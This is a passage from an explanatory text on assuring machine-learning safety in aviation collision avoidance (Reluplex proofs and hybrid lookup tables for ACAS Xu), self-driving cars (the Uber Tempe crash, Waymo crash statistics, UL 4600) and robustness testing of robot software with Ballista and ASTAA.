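4. If the same node has needed correcting five times, it splits the problem into one case where the node is on and another where it is off.
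5. Along the way, it narrows the range of values that each variable can take, which often settles whether other nodes are on or off.

The search ends when Reluplex finds values that satisfy every condition, which gives a counterexample, or when every case leads to a contradiction, which proves the property.

A tiny network shows why narrowing the ranges helps. Suppose its output is ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*), and the program must check whether the output can exceed 1 when *x* is between 0 and 1. The second node receives −*x*, which is never positive, so it always outputs 0. The first node passes on *x*. The output therefore equals *x* and can't exceed 1, so the program never has to split the problem into cases. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about a tenth of the nodes was often enough to settle all the others.

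### What Katz and colleagues proved, and at what cost

They tested ten properties. Some applied to nearly all of the 45 networks and others to just one.

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, counterexamples for 35 | 23 hours |
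| The advisory is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two properties) | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| The advisories are consistent in a particular region, such as "strong right" when an aircraft is close and approaching from the left (four properties) | 1 each | All proved | 89 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | Ran out of time |
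| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |

Reluplex proved the property in 130 of the 171 separate cases, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five. The successful runs took a little over ten days of computing in total.

The counterexamples were useful too. The 35 networks that failed the second property strongly tended to repeat the previous advisory. The researchers later decided that this was acceptable, so the requirement was unnecessary. The counterexample to the last property was more serious because the network disagreed with the lookup table, as simulations had already suggested, and the developers planned to retrain it.

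Katz and colleagues also checked whether small disturbances of an input could change the advisory. For one input, it took six seconds to prove that the smallest disturbance couldn't change it, and about four hours to prove the same for a disturbance ten times as large. Proving the same for all inputs at once was possible only for small networks.

This was a large advance on earlier programs, which could handle networks with only 10 to 20 hidden nodes. But Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method stays fast on every network as networks grow.

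### What the proofs left out

None of the ten properties states that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Each property covers a single moment, but in flight every advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input. Proving that the aircraft stay apart requires analysing this whole loop. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) did so by working backwards from unsafe states, and found the network unsafe. This doesn't contradict Reluplex, because a network can satisfy nearly all of its stated properties and still guide an aircraft into danger. Christensen and colleagues cite earlier work that did prove collision avoidance in the whole loop for the networks in HCAS and VCAS, simplified open-source systems for horizontal and vertical avoidance.

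The proofs also assume that the inputs are correct. If a sensor reports the wrong distance to another aircraft, the network can respond correctly to the reported distance and still give the wrong advice for the actual one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) uses ACAS Xu as an example of formal verification and requires developers to show that the mathematical model is valid, including its assumptions about the environment.

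Engineers who rely on Reluplex must also trust its arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and rounding errors can build up over the millions of steps Reluplex performs. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and restored the equations from the originals if it exceeded one in a million. They say this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Exact arithmetic would be at least ten times slower. They also suggested that Reluplex could produce a proof for a separate checker to verify. Engineers would then need to trust only the checker, which could be much simpler than Reluplex.

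### Keeping the table where the network differs

The lookup table contains an accepted answer for each situation it covers, so engineers can compare the network with the table directly instead of choosing ten properties. Damour, De Grancey and colleagues used the table to design a hybrid system in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (2021).

The researchers divided the possible inputs into boxes whose corners are neighbouring entries in the table. For each box, they tried to prove that the network could give only advisories found at the box's corners. If one corner has "weak left" and another "clear of conflict", the network is allowed to give either. A fast approximate program, DeepPoly, checked the boxes in about a quarter of an hour. Reluplex and a similar program then spent two to three days on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided. Wherever the proof failed, the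 researchers stored the original table entries in what they called a *safety net*.

In flight, a small module checks whether the current input lies in one of the stored boxes. If it does, the aircraft uses the table's advisory; otherwise it uses the network's. Any errors the network makes in the stored boxes therefore don't affect the aircraft. Christensen and colleagues report that the networks in the two best versions take up about 122 MB and 218 MB, and the stored entries 162 kB and 39 kB, respectively. The study covered only two fixed speeds and a single value of the time to loss of vertical separation, which left 304,000 boxes.

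Christensen and colleagues published an open version for HCAS and VCAS in August 2026. They ran the networks on every point in the table, rather than using a verification program, and stored each point where the advisory was wrong.

| System | Points where the network is right | Size of networks | Size of stored points |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCAS (horizontal) | 99.65% | 3.22 MiB | 1.54 MiB |
| VCAS (vertical) | 97.77% | 1.44 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

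Both systems fit into 512 MB and answer in less than a tenth of a millisecond on a workstation, although one advisory per second is enough. The stored points make up 99.4% of the vertical system, but the researchers estimate that a more compact format would reduce the whole system to about 20 MiB. Because the stored points correct every error the network makes, a better network makes the system smaller but no more correct, and even the worst network the researchers trained would pass.

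This method is simpler than Damour and colleagues' proofs but covers less. It guarantees agreement only at the points in the table, and a real aircraft's distance and angle will nearly always lie between them. The software therefore rounds each situation to the nearest point before choosing an advisory, and somebody has to show that this rounding is safe. Reluplex and the box method cover the values between points.

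HCAS and VCAS are also much simpler than the real systems. HCAS assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full range of conditions in ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion points per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. They present their work as a demonstration of the method and warn against treating the sizes as estimates for a certified product.

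The hybrid removes nearly all need to trust the learned part, but it requires a complete table of correct answers. If hospitals had such a table for chest X-rays, they would hardly need to test the software on random patients. Users also have to trust the table, including the designers' assumptions about how other aircraft move.

### Monitor, switch and fallback

Most systems have no such table, but engineers can sometimes state a simple rule that the system must never break. They can then check during operation that the system follows the rule, which is called *runtime verification*. A *monitor* compares the current situation with the rule, a *switch* takes control away from the AI if the system is close to breaking it, and a *fallback* brings the system to safety. The hybrid ACAS Xu has the same three parts, except that engineers have worked out beforehand where the network is unreliable.

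Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain part of the airspace, called a *geofence*. Inside the fence, AI can fly it in any way. A conventional navigation system determines the drone's position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the drone is about to leave. ASTM's industry standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269-17, endorses this kind of design.

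The monitor has to act early enough for the fallback to work. Suppose the drone flies straight towards the boundary at 20 metres per second. If the fallback takes two seconds to respond and then slows the drone by 4 metres per second every second, the drone covers 40 metres before it starts braking and 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres while braking. The monitor must therefore intervene at least 90 metres from the boundary, or 95 metres if the measured position can be wrong by 5 metres. Strong wind would increase the distance. Engineers can check these calculations by conventional methods, without knowing how the AI chooses its route.

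A simple guard also makes the combined failure rate easier to calculate, because a guard without faults misses nothing, however difficult the case. If engineers can assure a guard so strongly that it is "possibly perfect", in Bloomfield and Rushby's phrase, they can multiply the AI's failure rate by the probability that the guard contains any fault. For example, if the AI would steer the aircraft out of the fence on one flight in a thousand, and engineers are 99% confident that the guard is faultless, the aircraft would leave the fence on at most about one flight in 100,000.

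Users of the drone must still trust the navigation system, the map of the fence, the switch, the fallback, and whoever decided that staying inside the fence is enough. If people walk underneath, the drone can crash into one of them without crossing the boundary, even if the guard works correctly. An unnecessary intervention can also be dangerous, for instance if the fallback turns the drone into the path of another.

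Designers can sometimes change the task to make a guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own isolated track, so that its guard doesn't need AI to recognise cars and pedestrians.

### The state of network verification and aviation guidance

Verification has improved since 2017, but it still cannot fully cover large networks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends Reluplex to convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition. Other programs, such as DeepPoly, compute a range guaranteed to contain every possible output. This is much faster, but the range may be too wide to show whether the network meets a requirement. Christensen and colleagues cite a comparison of methods for aircraft collision avoidance that found no existing tool was both scalable and *complete*, meaning able in principle to settle every question.

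Aviation authorities face a more basic problem with learned software. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that developers of ordinary aircraft software must link each function to a documented requirement and show by testing that the software meets it. Nobody can do this for the individual weights of a neural network. Christensen and colleagues report that developers have made machine learning compatible with existing standards for some applications, such as recognising runway signs, up to *design assurance level* C. Levels B and A, which cover functions whose failure would be more serious, need new methods.

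The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is developing certification guidance for machine learning. Its concept paper extends the usual development process with steps for preparing data, training the model and verifying the result. Applicants must also bound how much worse a model could perform on new inputs than on its training data. EASA concedes that the bounds from statistical theory are usually too loose for large networks. Christensen and colleagues argue that their hybrid solves this problem because checking every point leaves no error to estimate. They are right about the points in the table, but their argument relies on their own interpretation of EASA's objectives.

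EASA (2026) describes the guidance as unfinished. The agency published the second issue of its concept paper in March 2024 and a proposed third issue in June 2026. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. EASA intends these specifications to cover the areas of aviation named in the Act and later to allow AI in other areas. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas.

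One of EASA's principles for AI-based tools that aviation organisations use follows the same logic as a guard. A tool may not need approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output without such a check, the tool needs approval in proportion to the risk.

Industry is writing its own standard, which the American body SAE International calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart EUROCAE calls ED-324. The two set up a joint committee in 2019. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. The committee's slides from that month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), give June 2026 as the target for publication, but Christensen and colleagues still called the standard forthcoming in August 2026. EUROCAE lists several supporting documents as drafts. One covers *reinforcement learning*,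 in which a model learns by trial and error, and has a target date of June 2027.

Engineers have already tried parts of the draft. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) applied some of its steps to an industrial system, starting with the conditions in which the system should work, then choosing a model that met limits on accuracy, memory and response time. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* used ACAS Xu to develop patterns for assurance cases under the new standard.

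### Proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend mathematical guarantees to much more capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) argues that AI may soon be at least as safety-critical as infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards. Above certain levels of risk or capability, developers would have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. The proposal combines a model of the world, a precise specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that checks whether the AI meets the specification within that model. Its supporters think research could plausibly make this feasible, and that the resulting systems could compete with those that lack guarantees.

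Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative and would put the main effort into tolerating faults instead.

ACAS Xu provides evidence for both sides. It shows that researchers can prove useful facts about a neural network for every input in a region, and that a verifier can find errors. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because each network had only five inputs and 300 hidden nodes, and there was a table of accepted answers. Even so, the first proofs left out a model of how the aircraft would move, and a later analysis that included one found the prototype unsafe. On this evidence, it is fair to call the approach "speculative" for a general-purpose assistant, because somebody would have to write a specification of safe behaviour and a model of the people who use it, and either could be wrong.

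This isn't a reason to give up the research, though, and the two approaches may be more similar than they look. A verifier that can check each action a model proposes doesn't have to prove anything about the inside of the model. It would then be the kind of guard that Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and engineers could start with tasks where the rule is as simple as the drone's fence.

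## Self-driving cars: road evidence and unreliable perception

A drone can stay inside its fence without AI because an ordinary navigation system can measure the drone's position. A self-driving car must also locate everyone else on the road, and conventional software does this only crudely. The car's *perception*, the part that turns sensor readings into a picture of the road, therefore relies on machine learning. This makes perception very hard to guard, as a fatal crash in Arizona showed.

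### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The road was dry and lit. The car, a modified Volvo, was on a mapped route and within Uber's speed limit for tests. The car had radar, cameras and *lidar*, which measures distance with laser light, and the system reported no sensor failure. Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the software had interpreted Herzberg.

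| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between standing still and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
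| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its way |

Each time the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it stopped using its record of where she had been and predicted her path from the new category. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. The software therefore never identified that she was walking steadily across the road, although it tracked her until the crash.

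It also never classified her as a pedestrian. Even the correct classification might not have been enough, because the software gave pedestrians an expected destination only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict that someone would cross only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian and measured their movement. Fortune (2019) quotes the investigators' finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

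The remaining safeguards failed too. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. The human operator was supposed to take over, but she was streaming a television show and looked down until about a second before the crash. The software did not alert her when the delay began. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars, and it rarely checked whether the remaining one was watching the road. The car's design also disabled Volvo's own collision-avoidance system during automated tests.

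Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the object is reclassified, and brakes hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe. Fortune reports that, according to Uber, the new version would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is useful evidence that Uber repaired the known fault, but little evidence of how the software would handle situations that nobody has yet thought to replay.

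### A correct guard with the wrong picture

Bloomfield and Rushby divide a car's model of the world into two parts. The *local model* contains the road and the objects around the car. The *domain model* describes how such objects move, including braking distances and human reaction times. Engineers can write a conventional guard that uses the domain model to check each planned action, but the guard also needs a local model to check the action against.

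Suppose Uber's car had carried such a guard, with no faults in its software. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the local model contained a bicycle travelling along the neighbouring lane. The guard would have calculated that the car and the bicycle could pass each other safely, and would have let the car continue.

The car still had time to stop. Based on the speeds investigators recorded, it was about 48 metres from the point of impact and could have stopped in about 42 by braking as hard as Uber's limits allowed. By the time the software placed Herzberg in the car's path, only 22 metres were left, and the car needed at least 27 to stop. The guard could therefore have had correct physics and still have acted too late.

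A guard can avoid this problem if it uses its own, simpler picture of the surroundings. For instance, conventional software could use radar to detect any obstacle ahead and apply the brakes. Engineers can assure such software more easily, but it covers only some of the hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby cite an American study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They also report tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but did nothing against sideways collisions at intersections.

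Many different events can lead to an accident, but in the last second a car can do little except brake or swerve, so a simple guard might not need to identify what caused the danger. It would still have to select the right response. A guard that brakes for every unidentified object would stop for an empty cardboard box, and the driver behind might not stop in time. Uber added its one-second delay to avoid such false alarms, but in this case the delay removed the last chance to slow the car substantially.

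### Two systems that fail on the same cases

Engineers can also add a second perception system that works differently. Suppose each system fails once in 10,000 demands. If their failures are independent, both fail together with probability

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸,

or once in a hundred million demands. This is an enormous improvement from two rather ordinary systems, but it depends entirely on their independence.

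Now suppose that one situation in a thousand is hard, perhaps because somebody is pushing a bicycle across a dark road. Each system fails in a tenth of the hard situations and never in the easy ones. Each still fails once in 10,000 demands overall. But even if neither system influences the other, both fail with probability

10⁻³ × 10⁻¹ × 10⁻¹ = 10⁻⁵.

They now fail together a thousand times more often than the simple calculation predicts, only because they find the same situations difficult.

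John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in an experiment published in 1986. Working separately, programmers at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification. The programs had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs.

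Most of the programs were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, and on some inputs as many as eight did. This was far more than independence would predict, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level. Different programmers had made similar mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem. The programs were small and written by students, so the figures don't transfer to cars, but the result shows that separate development isn't enough to justify multiplying failure rates.

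Learned models can fail together for other reasons too. Two teams may train on similar data, and developers often use another AI system to label the data because there is too much to label by hand. If that system mislabels a certain kind of object, both teams' models can learn the same mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby also cite research on altered images that can disrupt any image classifier, not only the one the attacker built them for. This is evidence that different models share weaknesses, but because the images are deliberate attacks, engineers can't use them to estimate how often two cameras will overlook the same pedestrian.

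Combining models still helps on average. Bloomfield and Rushby report evidence that groups of perception systems are more reliable than their individual members. But it is hard to show how much a particular combination helps. To support a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁸ by testing alone, engineers would need about 300 million demands without a joint failure, the kind of test they had hoped to avoid. They can realistically show a modest degree of independence, or find signs that it is missing.

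### What diversity can contribute to a car

Nuclear power stations use three different systems. An ordinary control system runs the plant, and a second system intervenes if conditions approach a limit. If both fail, a strongly assured shutdown system stops the reactor. The main safety claim depends on this third system, not on the three being independent. The second system is valuable because it makes emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive, less frequent.

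Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for cars. A main AI system drives, a second AI system focuses on safety, and a conventional emergency guard brakes if necessary. If the main system detects a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, the safety system could treat the box as an unknown obstacle and change lanes early, so the emergency guard would rarely have to brake hard.

The second system needs its own local model for this to work. Several existing proposals check only the car's actions and use the main system's model, so they can't protect a pedestrian whom that model omits. A separate model could be simpler, and might put a wide safety zone around every object without trying to identify it. This might have helped in Tempe, where the car detected something in time but kept reclassifying it. But the two models will sometimes differ, and a car that stops every time they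 do would be impractical.

Combining both systems' results in one model removes that disagreement, but the method used to combine them can also be faulty, as Uber's was. Bloomfield and Rushby say developers now use better methods but nobody knows how to assure them.

They prefer a perception system that predicts what its sensors should register next and looks for a reason when the prediction is badly wrong. If a vehicle ahead disappears, the system could infer that it is hidden behind a white truck that the system failed to recognise against the clouds, and slow down. They also suggest different emergency guards for different conditions, such as radar and braking in dense traffic, and cameras and speed control on a motorway. A reliable detector would have to choose the right guard. These designs are promising, but it is still difficult to show that the simple guards cover enough hazards without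 intervening too often.

### How many miles without a death?

Since nobody can yet assure perception from its design, developers rely heavily on experience from the road. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how much driving this would take. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The sample-size formula used for the X-ray software gives

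*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet has to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. If one person dies, the distance rises to about 435 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to drive 275 million miles.

Showing that a system is unsafe takes much less driving than showing that it is safe. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. It had only 6 of the 14 driving skills they checked. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. A test of a few thousand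 miles is enough to reject such a system, and it can reveal dangerous situations that the developers did not know about. But a crash-free test of that length would not justify a claim about how often a system causes deaths.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has driven almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares the cars' crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who caused them.

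| Outcome | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Crashes that injured pedestrians were 93% less frequent, and those that injured cyclists were 86% less frequent. The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars were in 88 with a reported injury, compared with an expected 169.

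For serious injuries, the percentages imply about 3 crashes instead of 58. An exact calculation that treats the benchmark as known gives a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 99% for the reduction. For crashes with any injury, the percentages imply about 183 instead of 1,024, and the same method gives 79% to 85%. Chance is therefore very unlikely to explain these differences.

These intervals don't cover errors in the comparison. Waymo reports every crash with an alleged injury to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while the human figures come from police records. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate for "any injury" to compensate. Without this correction, the number of crashes expected from human drivers would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't make this correction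 to the serious-injury figures.

In a September 2026 post, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and claimed that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. This is too strong, because 841 is the central estimate of the number of injury crashes avoided, not a lower limit. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the estimate would be about 510.

The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers and old cars. Comparing against it shows what happens when Waymo's cars replace average local driving, but not whether they drive better than a sober, attentive person in a new car. Researchers at the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied part of that question using insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that they found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92%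 fewer injury claims than for all drivers, and 86% and 90% fewer than for the newest human-driven cars. Modern safety equipment therefore explains little of the difference.

Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive most within each city, but it can't adjust for the time of day because it lacks suitable data on human mileage. Some of its cars travel empty, so nobody inside can be hurt. This probably affects the result only slightly, since airbag deployments, which don't depend on passengers, fell by the same 82%.

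Waymo publishes these figures and produced the studies behind the method. Those studies were peer-reviewed, and outsiders can download the data and recalculate the results from crash reports that NHTSA publishes, but they still depend on Waymo for the number of miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need the mileage because it compares which types of crash driverless cars and people have, instead of how often they crash. Its findings fit Waymo's, because the types that Waymo reports as greatly reduced, such as crashes at intersections, should also make up a smaller share of the total. This comparison can't show that driverless cars crash less often overall.

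### Deaths, new software and new cities

An early Waymo comparison covered just over 7 million miles, which *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) judged too little for claims about fatal accidents. Even at 271 million miles, Waymo didn't report fatal crashes separately. In the edition of its safety page with data to March 2026, it explained that it hadn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result.

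The national rate that Kalra and Paddock used implies about three deaths over 271 million miles. At that rate, there would still be a 5.2% chance of seeing no deaths, just above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. The low total for "serious injury or death" is encouraging because that category includes fatal crashes. But the total is only about three crashes, and if all of them were fatal, Waymo's record on deaths would look roughly average.

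Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated the company's software in the drivers' place. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This makes it plausible that Waymo's cars prevent deaths, since they don't speed or drive drunk. But simulations of human crashes can't show how often the software would cause new kinds of fatal crashes.

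The record also combines many versions of the software. Suppose a new version has driven 20 million miles without a death. If engineers use only those miles, they can claim only that the death rate is at most about 15 per 100 million miles, nearly fourteen times the human rate. To use the older miles too, they need good reasons to believe that the update has not introduced a new danger.

Waymo's comparison excludes motorways, and the five areas it covers get little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped beforehand. Waymo has since opened its service to the public in Houston and Dallas, which are not in the comparison, and plans to start in London and Munich. The existing record is a good reason to expect safe driving in these cities, but local roads, weather and habits could cause failures that are not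 in that record.

### Safety cases and indicators under UL 4600

A developer has to combine road data with other evidence to justify a new release. UL 4600, Underwriters Laboratories' standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case that combines this evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe it as one of several standards that set high-level objectives but let the developer choose how to meet them. This flexibility suits a technology that changes quickly, but it makes the quality of the argument and its reviewers very important.

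In templates for such arguments, Bloomfield and colleagues emphasize a step that engineers easily overlook. To argue that a car is safe, a developer usually shows that it meets a list of requirements. This works only if the list is clear, correct and complete, so the developer has to argue for that separately. For example, Uber's car could have met every requirement about pedestrians at crosswalks, and the safety argument would still have failed because people also cross elsewhere.

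Conditions may also change after a car is released. UL 4600 therefore has extensive requirements for *safety performance indicators*, measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that should stay at least one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty or faulty, but if the whole fleet does, the software or the safety case may be flawed.

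Suppose the violation rate claimed in the safety case is at most one in 10,000 encounters, but the fleet records 30 violations in 100,000. At the claimed rate, we would expect at most about 10, and the probability of 30 or more is less than one in a million if the encounters are independent. Engineers can then investigate before anyone is hurt. In Tempe, counting how often an object's classification changed could have served the same purpose.

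But such an indicator depends on accurate measurements. If the car doesn't detect a pedestrian, it won't record that it came too close. Developers therefore need other sources, such as human review of video, reports from the public and crash investigations. Some hazards don't involve a collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services, and a crash rate would leave out nearly all of them.

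Waymo also uses a safety case to decide whether a new version is ready. An outside auditor has examined its remote-assistance programme, in which staff give a car extra information in rare or confusing situations. According to Waymo, the auditor concluded that the programme follows good industry practice and that the cars still count as autonomous. The audit is relevant to the safety case because passengers have to trust these staff too, but it does not establish that the argument about the car's perception is sound.

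### Audits, tests and reports from the road

A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, in force since 2021, requires three of these checks. The approval authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and analysis, testers examine the car on a track and in real traffic, and the manufacturer must monitor cars in use and report critical incidents. Each check can find problems that the others miss. An audit can reveal a missing requirement, a test can show that a car doesn't behave as documented, and reports from the road can reveal situations that nobody expected. The regulation covers only a limited driving task, which makes the tests much easier to design than they would be for a self-driving taxi in a city.

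The United States had much weaker checks at the time of the Uber crash. The NTSB found no federal safety standards for automated driving systems, and companies could choose whether to send NHTSA a safety self-assessment. Arizona did not require a safety-focused application before tests on public roads. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and evaluate them continually. It also recommended that Arizona have experts review each company's plans for dealing with crashes and inattentive operators before granting a permit.

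NHTSA now requires companies to report crashes under its *Standing General Order*, and it can investigate if it suspects that reports are inconsistent. Outsiders need these reports to check Waymo's claims, but companies file them only after a crash. A review before the tests might have found two of the problems in Tempe, since the design made no provision for jaywalkers and the company chose to remove the second operator. Reviewers could have questioned both without understanding how the perception model worked.

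## Stress tests of robot software with invalid inputs

In Tempe, Uber's sensors worked, but the software misinterpreted their measurements. Engineers also need to know what a robot does when a sensor fails or another program sends it invalid data. In *robustness testing*, testers send a program invalid, extreme or badly timed inputs and check whether it crashes, freezes or breaks a safety limit. This is a form of *fault injection*, which means causing a fault on purpose to see how a system responds.

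Testers can run robustness tests without the source code or the supplier's assurances. Testing whether a program gives correct results requires a specification, which buyers of finished software often lack. But Kropp, Koopman and Siewiorek (1998) point out in *Automated Robustness Testing of Off-the-Shelf Software Components* that "doesn't crash, doesn't hang" is enough of a specification for a robustness test. The operating system reports whether a program ended abnormally, and a timer shows whether it has frozen.

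Testing from outside can reveal mistakes that inspecting the code would miss. Developers often measure how much of their code the tests have run, but that figure can't include a safety check that nobody wrote. Koopman made this point in *Mutation Testing* (2016).

### Ballista's awkward values

Kropp and colleagues worked on Ballista, a project at Carnegie Mellon University that automated these tests. They collected awkward values for each type of data, such as 0, −1 and the largest number the computer can store for whole numbers. A program then tries the values in combination. For the function that reads from a file, Ballista has 13 values for the file, 15 for the area of memory and 16 for the length, which gives 3,120 tests. With only 190 values for 20 types of data, the researchers could test 233 functions without writing a separate test program for each.

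The collection also contains ordinary values, because handling one error correctly can hide a failure to handle another. Several operating systems accept a request to write zero bytes even if the memory address is invalid. Only a request with a valid length reveals that the bad address causes a crash.

Koopman, Sung and colleagues had already defined a scale for the severity of failures, known by the acronym CRASH, in *Comparing Operating Systems Using Robustness Benchmarks*.

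| Grade | What happens | Did Ballista detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | The whole system crashes or freezes | Yes |
| Restart | The tested program freezes | Yes |
| Abort | The tested program ends abnormally | Yes |
| Silent | The program reports no error although it should | No |
| Hindering | The program reports the wrong error | No |

In 1998 Kropp and colleagues tested ten operating systems that offered the same standard functions. Between 42% and 63% of the functions failed at least one test. The average failure rate per function ranged from 10% on AIX to 23% on QNX, and on three other systems a single call could crash the whole computer. *Robustness testing of the Microsoft Win32 API* (Shelton, Koopman and Devale, 2000) reports over two million tests on six versions of Windows.

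The 10% failure rate for AIX applies to deliberately difficult inputs, not everyday use. Kropp and colleagues say that predicting failure rates in normal operation is not the goal.

### Changing a robot's messages while it runs

*Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) adapted Ballista to robots. A robot's software is usually a group of programs that send each other messages about the robot's position, speed and plans. Many parts respond only when the robot is running and receiving feedback from its surroundings, so testers can't simply call one function at a time.

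The tool ASTAA (Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures) changes messages as they pass from one program to another. A test might set the speed to −1 in every message from a certain sensor between the tenth and twelfth second. Everything else passes unchanged, so the robot continues to operate.

The stress tests covered 17 systems over five years, including humanoid robots, industrial arms and unmanned land, air and sea vehicles. Most were prototypes. If a system had safety requirements, the testers turned them into *invariants*, rules that must hold whatever the input. For example, a robot must never move while its emergency stop is engaged. A monitor read the system's messages and reported violations, either live or from a recording. Similar monitors are used to protect systems in operation.

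Hutchison and colleagues analysed more than 150 bugs from 11 projects. About 69% caused a crash or a freeze, but this share is high partly because some systems had no safety requirements to check. In one system that had them, 64% of the bugs broke a requirement without any crash or freeze. Such bugs can be more dangerous, since a vehicle that speeds near people can do more harm than one whose software crashes and stops.

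Many bugs appeared only in particular circumstances. Of the 133 bugs the researchers could classify this way, 74 needed other messages before or after the bad value. One vehicle broke its speed limit only in reverse, because the software compared the limit with a negative speed. But the bad input was usually simple. A single wrong value in one field triggered 42% of the bugs, and one message with several wrong fields triggered another 22%.

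*Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) lists the typical causes of failure as badly handled decimal numbers, arrays of the wrong size, clocks that jump or run backwards, and lists that change while the software is using them. One robot froze when it received a very large angle. Software may bring an angle into the normal range by repeatedly subtracting a full turn, about 6.28 radians. But around 10¹⁷, neighbouring numbers in the common 64-bit format are 16 apart, so subtracting 6.28 changes nothing and the loop never ends.

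### From a bad speed reading to an unsafe command

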